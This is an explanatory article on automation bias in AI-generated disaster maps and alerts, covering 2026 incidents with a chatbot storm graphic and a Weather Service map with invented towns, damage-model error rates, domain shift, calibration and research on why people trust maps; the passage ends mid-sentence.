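# Automation bias in AI-generated maps and alerts, and the overrides, escalation thresholds and kill switches meant to counter it

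## What automation bias is, and which maps and alerts are meant

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first described it among pilots and other operators of complex machinery. It is now also a concern in disaster management, where artificial intelligence (AI) systems map floods, grade building damage from aerial photographs, forecast hazards and set off warnings. European science academies reviewed such uses for the European Commission in SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). A summary of their advice, ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, names early warning, damage assessment and decision support as promising applications and calls for human control over them.

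Human control depends on the person in control noticing when an output is wrong. An official who receives a flood map during a storm can seldom recompute it, but she can usually check it against a river gauge, a phone call from the street in question or a road atlas. Automation bias leads her to skip this check, or to trust the map over the gauge when the two disagree.

### Two incidents from 2026

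Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October 2026. It was a Category 2 storm with winds of 105 mph, according to KJZZ's *Isaias pummels the Gulf Coast, and plows through Alabama* (2026). A county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of violent wind that speeds up as it descends. He published the graphic, which was meteorologically wrong. Bittle (2026) reports the story second-hand in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*. A meteorologist told it to Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, and she told Bittle without naming the county or the manager.

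Sting jets are real, and this storm may have produced one. Some of its most destructive gusts, close to 120 mph, struck west of its center, where forecasters would not normally look for them. WLRN's *Isaias and the mysterious sting jet* (2026) reported that the Mobile office of the US National Weather Service was investigating a possible sting jet there, and that the National Hurricane Center had not confirmed one. Confirmation would not show that the chatbot's graphic was accurate, because the graphic could still have put the sting jet in the wrong place.

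The other incident is better documented. On a Saturday in January 2026, the Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod" outside the area of larger gusts, but neither town exists. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’*, for The Washington Post, that the agency admitted using generative AI for the base map, the background of places beneath the forecast data. The office deleted the post on Monday, the day the newspaper called. Gizmodo thought the replacement map also looked AI-generated, but with fewer mistakes.

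In each case, someone published a wrong picture without catching the error, but the checks needed to catch it were quite different. Anyone could have caught Orangeotild by looking in an atlas or reading the map slowly. Catching the sting jet error would have required a meteorologist, and Myers, who used the chatbot, was an emergency manager. He said that he wanted his stakeholders to focus on the risk to the county, and that the chatbot did what he wanted.

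No source documents harm from relying on either picture, or identifies a resident who acted or failed to act because of one. Isaias was linked to at least four deaths, but the causes given in Alabama Public Radio's *Residents of Alabama, Florida clean up from Isaias* (2026) are falling trees, a crash involving a downed tree and fumes from a generator. For the Idaho map, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* lists the residents of Camas Prairie and "epistemic integrity" among the harmed parties but describes no injury or loss. The wind forecast was mild in any case. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen that he did not think anyone would use generative AI for a high-impact event. Nine months later, a county official used it for Isaias, a high-impact event.

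Known incidents are probably a poor guide to how often this happens. A comic town name attracts attention, but reporters might well have missed a map with the right names and the wrong wind speeds. Bittle writes that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is already pervasive. Staff who use it against the rules have little reason to report its errors.

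### Commission errors and omission errors

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines the bias more broadly, as over-reliance on an automated system, and describes two kinds of error that result from it.

A commission error means acting on an automated output that is wrong. Suppose a flood map marks a wet car park as floodwater, and the duty officer sends her only rescue boat there although a patrol at the site has radioed that the ground is passable. An omission error means failing to act because the automated system gave no warning. Suppose the map misses water under the trees beside a campsite. With no flag on her screen, the officer leaves the campers where they are, although the gauge upstream has passed flood level.

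Omission errors are harder to notice, both at the time and afterwards. The officer with the boat can doubt the claim in front of her, while the officer with the quiet screen has to think to check the gauge without any prompt.

Either error can be attributed to automation bias only if one can show that contrary evidence existed and that the person had it or could easily have got it. An officer who follows a wrong map because there is no patrol, caller or gauge to check it against is using the best evidence available. Bias can also exist without an error, as when an officer never consults anything but the map and the map happens to be right.

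The British Post Office scandal meets that condition. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system's users accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, and so favored the unlikely theory that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. The Idaho map is also a fairly strong candidate for automation bias, since the contrary evidence was in every gazetteer. The Isaias graphic is a weaker candidate, because the manager may not have known enough meteorology to see a conflict and may have liked the picture for reasons that had little to do with trust in software.

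Kahn and colleagues locate the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organization. Mellen's reporting on Idaho suggests possible causes of each kind. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people without training in double-checking AI-generated images will not realize they are making a mistake. The Idaho image looked like an ordinary forecast at first glance. The Weather Service neither commonly used AI in public-facing material nor prohibited it, and it had lost hundreds of employees in the past year. Which of these factors mattered most in Missoula is unknown.

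Unlike the forecaster, a resident who sees the published map may not know that software drew any part of it. She trusts it because it comes from the Weather Service and looks precise and official. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and that the missing label was an oversight. Without a label, the public has little reason to check the map, so the checking has to happen before publication.

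### Misuse and disuse

People can also trust automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse", a term that here doesn't imply bad intent, and noted that it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The opposite is "disuse", failing to use automation that would have helped. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) summarized earlier research as finding that human operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

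Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a case of too much trust and a case of too little. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. A duty officer would make a similar mistake with a flood map by ignoring a correct alert after two false alarms from the same model.

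Safeguards against misuse can therefore cause harm themselves. Anything that makes officials more likely to doubt an output will also lead them to reject some correct ones. Whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system in which bias against the automation caused harm.

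Distrust can also spread from one technology to another. Wardle warned that errors like those in the Idaho map could make the public distrust forms of AI unrelated to graphics. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Weather Service's parent agency, had just announced a suite of AI-driven global weather models, which many weather experts welcomed. Gloninger answered that a graphic can be wrong even when the science behind the forecast models is sound. A resident who stops believing those forecasts because of Whata Bod has moved from misuse to disuse by treating two different products as one.

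### Four kinds of output

Maps and alerts that people loosely call "AI-generated" differ in how they are made and how their errors can be found.

**Some maps classify imagery.** A model takes an image from a satellite, aircraft or drone and assigns each pixel or building to a class, such as water or dry land, intact or destroyed. The map shows the present or the recent past, so someone on the ground can in principle check it. Many errors occur because different things look alike in the image. Smooth tarmac and calm water, for example, both reflect little of a satellite's radar signal back to it, so a model can mistake one for the other. It can also miss water under a dense canopy. According to Bittle, hundreds of companies are marketing AI tools to emergency managers for tasks that include flood damage assessment.

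**Maps that forecast a hazard** show where wind, water or fire may be in some hours or days. The model projects forward from recent observations, using either physical equations or patterns learned from past events. Officials can't check the forecast on the ground in advance. They can compare it with another model, the newest observations or an experienced forecaster's opinion, but all of these may be wrong too. When the forecast is a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether it was right. A calm day in Idaho, for example, does not refute a 10% chance of high winds. It can even be hard to establish what happened. After Isaias, WLRN explained, meteorologists had to piece the winds together from radar, satellite imagery, surface observations and computer models.

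**Maps drawn by a generative model.** A chatbot or image generator produces a picture that looks like a map from a written request. Unless the tool also calls on real mapping software, it plots no coordinates and calculates no hazard for any location, and the place names are shapes that resemble writing. The Isaias graphic appears to be of this kind. The Idaho map was a hybrid, since by the agency's account AI supplied only the base map beneath the forecast. Even so, a reader may be unable to tell from it whether her own town is the one with the 10% chance.

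AI's role in a third case is unconfirmed. In May 2026 officials in DeKalb County, Georgia, sent news organizations a map of suspected arson sites with roads in the wrong places and a street name in malformed letters. Two experts who examined it for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026) thought AI might have produced it but could not be certain. The interim fire chief apologized for the inaccuracies and said he did not know exactly how the map was made. One of the experts, Pascal Van Hentenryck of Georgia Tech, asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for a map of the same fires and got a picture that he found very convincing but that had similar mistakes. The county's mapping staff, who had no part in the first version, then made a new map.

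The memorable incidents so far have involved generated pictures of this sort, partly because their errors can be absurd. A single plausible error in a classification map is harder to notice, and the Orangeotild and sting jet cases don't show how well officials would catch one.

**Alerts triggered by a model** are messages, sirens or entries on a control-room screen that a system issues when a calculated value crosses a limit. For example, a river model might predict a level above the top of the embankment and trigger a text message to every phone in the valley. The recipient often has no picture to inspect and very little time. When the value stays below the limit, no alert arrives and people may assume there is no danger, which is how omission errors begin. These alerts differ from those that a chatbot only words, which are Bittle's main subject. There, an official has already decided to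 warn people, and software drafts the text. Poor wording may confuse people who needed the warning, but a faulty trigger can warn the wrong people or nobody.

A single warning system may combine several of these. It might classify a satellite image to find where the water is now, feed the result into a forecast and send an alert based on that forecast. An error in the first map can then reach the public as a text message that doesn't include the map.

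### Overrides and kill switches

An override is a person's decision to reject or change one output while the system keeps running. A kill switch is a control that stops a whole system or one of its functions, by hand or automatically. If the Missoula forecaster had rejected the base map and used another, that would have been an override. By Monday the map had already gone out, so the office could only recall it, which means withdrawing or correcting it after release. A kill switch would have removed image generation from every office at once, including any that were using it well, and staff would have needed another way to make base maps. The Weather Service offered a looser policy. Its spokeswoman told Mellen that the agency would discontinue AI in scenarios where it is not effective, but someone still has to decide when that is the case. An override is enough for a fault in one output,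 but a fault that is likely to recur calls for a kill switch. Less than six weeks before the Idaho post, the Rapid City office in South Dakota had put out a forecast image with misspelled places and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. The agency did not confirm that generative AI had made that image. If it had, the problem went beyond one map, and correcting maps one at a time would not have fixed it. Who may use either control depends on whether a person has to approve each output, only watches the system run, or decides whether to use it at all.

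## How uncertainty disappears between the model and the map

An official can only override a map if she has a reason to doubt it. Damage models usually provide one, because they calculate a probability for each building rather than a yes or no. But the map on her phone normally shows only red and green shapes, with no probabilities and little indication of what the model could not assess.

### From satellite image to screenshot

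Suppose a satellite photographs a town the day after a tornado crosses it. The photograph goes through much the same steps as the drone images in a system that Florida used after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes that system in detail.

Some information is missing from the satellite image itself, which shows nothing of the walls under an intact roof and little that is smaller than a pixel, here 30 centimeters or more across. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage grades for 15,814 hurricane-hit buildings based on satellite images with existing grades based on much sharper drone images. Annotators from two high schools, 83 in all, assigned the satellite grades, which the researchers then reviewed. The two sets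 disagreed for at least 29% of the buildings, and the satellite grades were milder. Where the drone grade was "minor damage", the satellite grade was more often "no damage" than "minor damage". The study had no ground inspections to establish which grade was right. But two satellite images of the same building led to different grades only 7% of the time, so variation among satellite images does not explain the gap.

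An image can also lose detail on its way to the model. At Dekle Beach, Florida, the wireless link was so poor that the drone crew sent a coarser copy of its imagery. When the model later ran on the original, it labeled 83% of the buildings differently. That percentage is rough because the site was small (the team corrected 46 building outlines there). The researchers judged the results from the coarser copy invalid and did not pass them on.

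The system next needs building outlines, which it gets from an existing dataset. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a model that labels every pixel and a system that then adds up the labels inside each outline to get one label for the building. That single label doesn't show where on the building the damage is or how far the pixels agreed. If the outline is misplaced, the sum also includes pixels from the lawn or part of the neighbor's roof. At Dekle Beach, correcting the outlines' positions changed 39% of the labels.

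Suppose the model for the tornado town gives one house a 0.52 probability of being destroyed and the house next door 0.98. A cut-off of 0.5 labels both "destroyed". It labels a third house, at 0.48, "intact", although that house's probability is only 0.04 lower than the first's.

Software then fills each outline with a color. The edges are crisp because a person or another model traced them from an older image, so their crispness doesn't indicate whether the label inside is right. After Debby, the Florida team delivered one version with the colored outlines over the photograph and another with the outlines alone. Only the first version lets a manager look at a roof and disagree with its color.

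The base map, the layer that generative AI drew in the Idaho wind forecast, goes underneath. It usually comes from a different source and an earlier date, so it may show a bridge that the storm carried away. Once the layers merge into one picture, a reader can't tell which parts anyone has assessed since the disaster.

A map's legend replaces each category's definition with a word or two. In the widely used Joint Damage Scale, "major damage" covers both a building with a partly collapsed roof and one surrounded by flood water or mud. A rescue team would want to know which it was heading for. Few legends give the cut-off or the hour the photograph was taken.

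Finally, someone shares a screenshot. The original file may let a user click on a building to read its score, but the screenshot doesn't, and it may cut off the legend. Officials have good reasons to want simple formats. After Debby, Florida's emergency managers asked for results they could open without mapping software, because the one mapping specialist at an operations center had quickly become overloaded. The researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. They had also supplied confidence scores, but as bar charts for each damage class, so a manager couldn't tell which of the red houses were doubtful. Few users seem to have minded not having this information. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners to use the system, only one audience question was about how the model had performed in testing.

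### What a red building means

Suppose the tornado destroyed 500 of the town's 10,000 buildings, or 5%. The model correctly classifies 85% of the destroyed buildings (its sensitivity) and 95% of the intact ones (its specificity).

Of the 500 destroyed buildings, the model marks 425 red and misses 75. Of the 9,500 intact buildings, it marks 5%, or 475, red by mistake. The map therefore shows 900 red buildings, of which 425, or 47%, are destroyed. This percentage is the positive predictive value, which a crew heading to a red building needs to know. It is much lower than the model's 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity because intact buildings outnumber destroyed ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

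Overall accuracy hides the problem, because the model is correct for 94.5% of the buildings and a map with no red on it would be correct for 95%.

The map is still useful for deciding where to look first. Among the 9,100 buildings that are not red, only about 1 in 120 is destroyed, so a red building is more than 50 times as likely to be destroyed as any other. But the map is not reliable enough for deciding which buildings to demolish. Manzini and colleagues cite a National Academies study of Hurricane Laura, after which people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of inspections. The people who graded the images made mistakes, and repairable houses were demolished as a result.

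The positive predictive value also depends on how bad the disaster was. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would produce these maps of 10,000 buildings:

| Buildings destroyed | Destroyed and red | Intact but red | Share of red buildings that are destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,700 | 400 | 81% |
| 5% | 425 | 475 | 47% |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |

The same differences can occur within a single map. The map uses the same red all over town, though a red building is probably destroyed if it is along the tornado's track, where much is in ruins, and probably a false alarm if it is on the far side of town.

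### Domain shift

The table uses the same error rates everywhere, but a model makes more errors when the place, season or hazard is unlike those in its training data. This loss of accuracy is called domain shift. SAPEA gives the example of a flood forecasting system that works well in one river basin but may fail in another, where the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, distinguish two causes. They treat the images from any disaster as a mixture, P(x) = πP<sub>d</sub>(x) + (1 − π)P<sub>n</sub>(x), where π is the share of buildings that are damaged, and P<sub>d</sub> and P<sub>n</sub> describe what damaged and undamaged buildings look like. A new disaster can change π, which is the effect in the table. It can also change how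 the buildings look, since a burned house does not look like one that a tornado tore apart.

Researchers mostly report the resulting losses as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. The model in the tornado town would score 61%. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 14 past disasters and tested it on three others. It scored 39% on a tornado, 30% on a volcanic eruption and 41% on a wildfire. It still classified 78% of buildings correctly on the eruption, but overall accuracy means little when most buildings are intact. The researchers then adapted the model to each new event using 400 damaged buildings that people had already labeled there, and the scores rose to between 83% and 92%. But someone has to find and label those buildings first, in the hours when officials most want a map. Adaptation can also lower the score. One rival method, which used no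 labels from the new event, scored 24% on the wildfire, worse than the model with no adaptation.

*Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (Gençoğlu and Ekenel, 2026) started from a model trained on past disasters. That model's F1 score for destroyed buildings was 87% on new images from the same disasters, but it fell to 41% on floods in Pakistan, 18% on the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and 10% on Hurricane Ida.

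The Ida score is low partly because only 0.26% of the building area in those images was destroyed, compared with about 5% in the original test. If misses and false alarms were equally common in the original test, the same error rates would give a score of roughly 36% on Ida. The rest of the drop, from 36% to 10%, must have another cause, such as differences in how the damage or the images looked. Rarity doesn't explain the Pakistan result, because the destroyed share there was slightly higher than in the original test.

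The Turkish result is also worrying because a map made from the model's output would have looked right almost everywhere, with errors mainly on the damaged buildings. The model located buildings there with an F1 score of 84% and scored 97% on undamaged ones, which made up more than 95% of the building area. It scored 0% on minor damage and 2.5% on major damage. Gençoğlu and Ekenel's best modifications raised the overall score for Pakistan from 30% to 57%, but for Turkey only from 25% to 27%.

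Other tests have found smaller losses. *BRIGHT* (2025) measures the overlap between predicted and true damage areas. Most models scored 48% to 52% in its standard test and averaged below 40% on unseen events. The Florida system, which officials used, had an average F1 score of 55% across five damage classes on four disasters that were not in its training data. Random guessing would have scored 17.5%. Manzini and colleagues inspected all of the system's outputs by hand before delivering them. Because losses vary this much, an agency can't use a published figure to predict how accurate its own model will be in the next disaster.

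### Missing data that looks like safety

If a map colors only destroyed buildings red, a building left uncolored may be intact, or it may be one of the 75 that the model missed. It may also be unassessed because it lay outside the edge of the photograph or under thick cloud, which blocks optical satellites' view. Coloring intact buildings green helps, but the unassessed ones then appear in the neutral gray of the base map, which also looks harmless. A green "no damage" label means only that no damage was visible from above, and flood water can ruin a ground floor without damaging the roof.

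When a model labels a damaged road as clear, the error tends to go uncorrected. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, responders in Florida used a model that labeled roads. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), they inspected the marked damage at once but largely ignored the roads labeled clear.

The model also never labels a building that is missing from the list of outlines. *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* (Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues, 2024) compared four sets of outlines as they stood around January 2023. Google, Microsoft and the mapping company Ecopia had used algorithms to extract theirs from satellite images, while volunteers had drawn most of those in OpenStreetMap. The researchers divided the continent into cells about 100 meters wide and recorded which datasets had a building in each.

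In Lagos, most built-up cells had buildings from three or all four datasets. In Cairo, most had buildings only from Google and Microsoft because Ecopia did not cover North Africa, though OpenStreetMap added some in the center. Kinshasa was missing from Microsoft's data. Across the river in Brazzaville, Microsoft's buildings stopped at a sharp edge, which suggests a missing tile of imagery. The totals could also differ greatly. For the Ethiopian state of Oromia, Google had 14.8 million buildings, Ecopia 13.2 million and Microsoft 2.2 million.

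A damage model that used Microsoft's outlines in Kinshasa would have had no buildings to label, so its map would have shown no damage, however severe the disaster. Microsoft published a separate file showing which areas it had processed. Without that file, a user could not tell whether the algorithm had found no buildings in an area or had never processed it. Google attached a confidence score to each outline and left out those below 0.60, while Microsoft's outlines came with no score. Both companies have since released newer versions, so these gaps may have closed. Chamberlain and colleagues had no reliable reference map, so they could show that the datasets disagreed but not which was right. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (2025) notes that few studies assess the quality of the Google and Microsoft data.

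Poor outlines can also make the damage labels less accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reference outlines with automatically extracted ones, their adapted model did about as well as before on the tornado and the wildfire, but its F1 score on the volcanic eruption fell from 83% to 61%.

Hazard forecasts can have the same fault. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data* draws from work on maps that warn of atrocities in South Sudan. Remote areas with few people to report violence are underrepresented in the records, so a model trained on those records may learn where reporting is good instead of where danger is high. The map can then make a district with few reports look calm.

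Generative models leave no blanks on a map. Ordinary mapping software draws a town name or a border from a stored record with coordinates, and if the record is missing, the space stays empty. An image generator working alone has no such records. It has learned from its training pictures which shapes and colors tend to occur together, and it fills the whole canvas to fit those patterns. Because maps usually have a name beside a road junction, it puts a name there whether or not there is a town. It draws borders the same way, so a generated line around an evacuation zone may bend like a real boundary but follow no actual street.

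Training on real images with known answers ties a generative model more closely to the evidence. *GeBDA* (2026) presents a model that outputs, as text, boxes around buildings and a damage grade for each. Its building counts matched the true ones almost perfectly, but it sometimes split a large building into several boxes. A user who took each box for a separate house would infer boundaries that do not exist.

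### Calibration and keeping the probabilities

Agencies don't have to discard the probabilities. They add only one number per building, which software can store beside the label and show as a lighter or darker shade. It is harder to make sure the probabilities are accurate.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of the buildings it gives a 0.7 probability of being destroyed, about 70% should be destroyed. Neural networks' raw scores are often too extreme, so only 80% of the buildings that score 0.98 might be destroyed. Developers check calibration on buildings whose condition they know and that the model did not train on. They group these buildings by score and compare each group's average score with the share that was destroyed. If the two differ in a regular way, developers can fit a curve that converts raw scores into better probabilities.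 But a calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave every building in the tornado town a 5% probability would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of them were destroyed, but it would not help rescuers decide where to go.

Calibration can also fail in a new disaster. If only the share of destroyed buildings has changed, multiplying each building's odds by the new overall odds of destruction and dividing by the old ones corrects the scores. For example, if a model was calibrated where 5% of buildings were destroyed (odds of 1 to 19) and is used where 1% were (1 to 99), a score of 0.5, or even odds, becomes odds of 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. If damage also looks different in the new event, this correction is not enough, and only labeled buildings from that event can show how far off the scores are.

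A single score does not show how much it depends on accidents of training and processing. Developers can estimate this by training several models from different starting points and measuring how much their scores for each building vary. They can also run one model repeatedly on slightly altered inputs, with the outlines shifted by a meter or the image made coarser. If a house drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when its outline moves, there is little reason to trust its label. Such a test might have flagged many of the labels at Dekle Beach. It is less likely to catch errors caused by domain shift, because models trained on the same old disasters can all make the same error.

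Combining pixel predictions into one prediction per building can also hide uncertainty. A roof may cover 400 pixels, but one shadow can cause the model to misclassify all of them. Treating the pixels as independent evidence would therefore make the prediction for the building look far more certain than it is.

Calibrated probabilities are especially useful for estimating totals. If each of 200 buildings in a district has a 10% probability of being destroyed, the expected number of destroyed buildings is 20. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 4, but shared causes such as haze make it larger. A map that marks buildings red only above a cut-off of 0.5 shows no red buildings in this district.

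Manzini and colleagues argue that it is inappropriate to return one label for a building based on one view, because drone and satellite grades disagree so often. They want systems to return calibrated labels that reflect the range of views, but they do not say how to compute them.

An agency without any of this can still measure how accurate its map is. A crew that visits 100 randomly chosen red buildings can estimate the positive predictive value to within about ten percentage points, and the legend can then say that roughly half of the red buildings are destroyed. Estimating how many destroyed buildings the map missed takes far more visits, because 100 randomly chosen buildings not marked red would contain, on average, less than one destroyed building. The crew could find none and still not know whether the map had missed 20 buildings or 200.

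## Why people believe maps

Cartographers have long claimed that people trust maps more readily than other kinds of information, partly because of visual authority, the credibility a map gains from looking precise, official and realistic, whatever its accuracy. If an official already believes that every building marked red on a damage map is destroyed, a note in the legend that only half of them are won't help. If visual authority is strong, officials will check an AI-generated flood map less carefully than the same predictions in a list, and automation bias will be worse for maps than for other automated advice. The cartographers' claim is plausible, but few experiments have tested it and their results are mixed.

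### Five proposed reasons

Prestby's *Situating Trust in Cartography* sorts cartographers' arguments into five reasons for trusting maps and matches each with a psychological theory. Several of the theories come from the MAIN model, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008. According to this model, people who face more information than they can examine judge its credibility from surface cues, which trigger mental shortcuts called heuristics.

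Maps seem authoritative because, for most of the last century, government agencies and other expert organizations made most of them and held them to high standards. A legend, a north arrow or a scale bar can remind readers of that history and trigger the authority heuristic, the rule of thumb that experts are reliable. Readers who couldn't make a map themselves may also assume its maker is more skilled than they are. Map elements such as north arrows are less informative now that image generators can draw them.

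Maps also seem objective because they appear to come from measurements and to leave nothing out. Prestby attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature improves people's impression of the rest. Numbers in the legend make the whole map look factual, and so does an unbroken surface of color that hides missing data.

The third reason is realism. Satellite images, familiar coastlines and the view from above trigger the realism heuristic, "seeing is believing". A map also places its data over towns and roads that the reader knows exist, which can make the data seem equally real. On a damage map, the photograph that lets a manager check a label may also make her more likely to believe the label without checking it.

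Maps are also everywhere, and people tend to like and trust what they see often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Prestby cites a study in which users of Waze and Google Maps tended to put more trust in the app they used more, though they may have used it more because they already trusted it. Drivers find out on every trip whether the app was right, but few people ever get to test a hazard map, so the trust they learned from navigation apps may be misplaced in hazard maps.

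Finally, maps are useful because they show things that readers can't see for themselves. Readers therefore have to rely on them, and Prestby suggests that the halo effect makes useful maps seem trustworthy. An official in a windowless operations center depends on the map in this way, though that dependence alone is not automation bias.

Prestby says it remains unclear whether these arguments and theories are valid. Many of the arguments date from the mid to late 1900s, before people carried maps on their phones. Not all of the theories predict more trust. The heuristic-systematic model, which he also uses, holds that people rely on shortcuts when they lack the motivation or capacity to examine a message, and study it closely when they have both. Visual material may make uninvolved people less critical, but may prompt people who care about the topic to look harder and notice poor information.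 A duty officer in a flood cares a great deal but is also overloaded, so the model doesn't clearly predict whether she will study the map or simply accept it.

### Official looks and official sources

There is better evidence that appearance affects what people say they trust. Prestby's review *Trust in maps* (2023) covers 25 studies of trust in maps and other visualizations. In one, Muehlenhaus (2012) asked participants to rank maps in four styles. They put most trust in the one that looked scientific and official, with plenty of data and all the standard map elements. A sensationalist map full of illustrations came second, although participants thought it biased and somewhat inaccurate. They rated a plain, minimal map well on bias and accuracy but ranked it third. Their trust therefore did not follow their own opinions of accuracy. The styles differed in many ways, so the experiment can't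 show which features made participants trust the official-looking map most.

Lin and Thornton (2021) came closer to isolating visual authority by varying how attractive a visualization was, through its resolution, color saturation and fonts, separately from how deceptive it was. A deceptive world map, for example, left out some countries. They tested six types of visualization, including maps, across six topics. Participants trusted the attractive versions significantly more, while deceptiveness made no significant difference to trust. Participants' belief that whoever made the attractive versions was more competent accounted for the whole effect of attractiveness. That inference is reasonable only if making a good-looking map takes skill, which it doesn't with an image generator. However, participants may not have noticed the deceptions. The result also combines all six types of visualization,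 so it doesn't show that attractiveness increases trust in maps more than in charts.

An official source doesn't always add credibility. Li and colleagues (2018) found that charts about nuclear fuel seemed significantly less credible with the US Department of Energy's logo than with a prestigious university's. Peck and colleagues (2019) showed visualizations to residents of rural Pennsylvania and then revealed who had made them. After learning that a map of drug overdoses came from The New York Times, liberal participants ranked it higher and conservative ones lower. A flood map with a federal logo may likewise persuade some residents and put off others.

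Readers may also credit the wrong source. According to *Trust in maps*, research suggests that people judge information relayed through several sources by the one they see most directly. In the Idaho case, that was the Weather Service, whose name was on the post, not the software that drew the base map.

### Naive realism

People may want realistic maps even when simpler ones would serve them better. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) used the title phrase to mean a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They traced it to the mistaken beliefs that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. The brain takes in only a small part of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions. People therefore make the same errors with realistic displays as in ordinary vision, and don't notice them.

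Their evidence comes mainly from their own studies for the US Navy. In one series, users compared small three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft with the abstract symbols that military screens normally use. They preferred the pictures and expected to do better with them, but identified objects better with the symbols. Realistic pictures of aircraft look alike because real aircraft do, whereas the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart. In perspective views of terrain, viewers underestimated distances into the scene, and the error grew toward the back.

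The same preference affected how people kept track of changes. Users monitoring a busy display sometimes noticed changes at a rate close to chance. A plain table that automatically listed important changes improved their response times by up to 80% and eliminated misses. Many participants had expected an instant replay of events to be useful, but it was worse than no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones. An operations center choosing between an animated flood map and a list of newly flooded roads might face a similar trade-off.

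Smallman and St. John suggest caricature, which keeps the features that matter for the task and drops the rest. They also suggest unobtrusive aids, such as the table of changes and gentle warnings about errors users are likely to make. On a damage map, these suggestions could mean muting the photograph and marking the unassessed blocks.

*Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (Hegarty, Smallman and Stull, 2012) reports three experiments with weather maps. In the first, undergraduates answered questions using maps with different numbers of irrelevant variables and judged which maps would work best. The irrelevant variables made them slower and less accurate, but they still favored complex, realistic-looking maps about one third of the time. The second experiment tracked students' eyes and found that they looked more often at both relevant and irrelevant areas of such maps. The third compared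 students with experienced meteorologists. The meteorologists were just as likely to prefer realistic maps and more likely to add extra weather variables, and they too were slower and less accurate with complex maps.

The review *Decision making with visualizations* summarizes this work as showing that novices prefer realistic maps. But one third is a minority, so the first experiment shows that people often choose badly, not that most people prefer realism. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More*, an item on Hegarty's later review of such research, reports her view that extra detail could be useful in some situations. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the question may reasonably want more variables on the screen.

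*Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making* (Chong, 2017) tested interactive maps rather than static ones. Forty students at the University of Arizona played the part of land managers. Half were graduate students with experience in resource management and mapping software, whom Chong calls experts, and half were undergraduates with neither kind of experience. Each ranked possible sites by vegetation, roads, slope and rainfall, once on a flat map and once on a three-dimensional map with aerial photographs draped over the terrain. The task required no elevation data, so the third dimension was unnecessary. Because of software errors, the analysis included only 38 participants.

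| | Flat map | Three-dimensional map |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 701 seconds | 834 seconds |
| Average accuracy of rankings | 92% | 96% |
| Participants who thought they were more accurate with it | 11 | 16 |

Participants took 19% longer with the realistic map, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. They were poor judges of their own performance. Of the 38 participants, 29 thought they were faster with the flat map, but only 20 correctly named the display they were fastest with. Only 12 correctly named the one they were most accurate with. Chong counts 13 of the 16 who favored the three-dimensional map as victims of naive realism, but many participants scored 100%, so there was little difference between the displays for them to detect. The students also had no time limit and received a bonus for correct answers, which encouraged them to check their work. An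 official with two minutes to decide might make more mistakes instead of taking longer, though the experiment can't establish that.

These tests used correct maps and measured how well people read them, so the results are not evidence of automation bias. Someone can prefer a realistic map, read it slowly and still reject it when a river gauge contradicts it.

### Realism and reliance on automated cues

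In the closest direct test, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens placed an automated aid within the image. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at two levels of realism. The aid cued the locations of some targets, and its cues were right either every time or 75% of the time.

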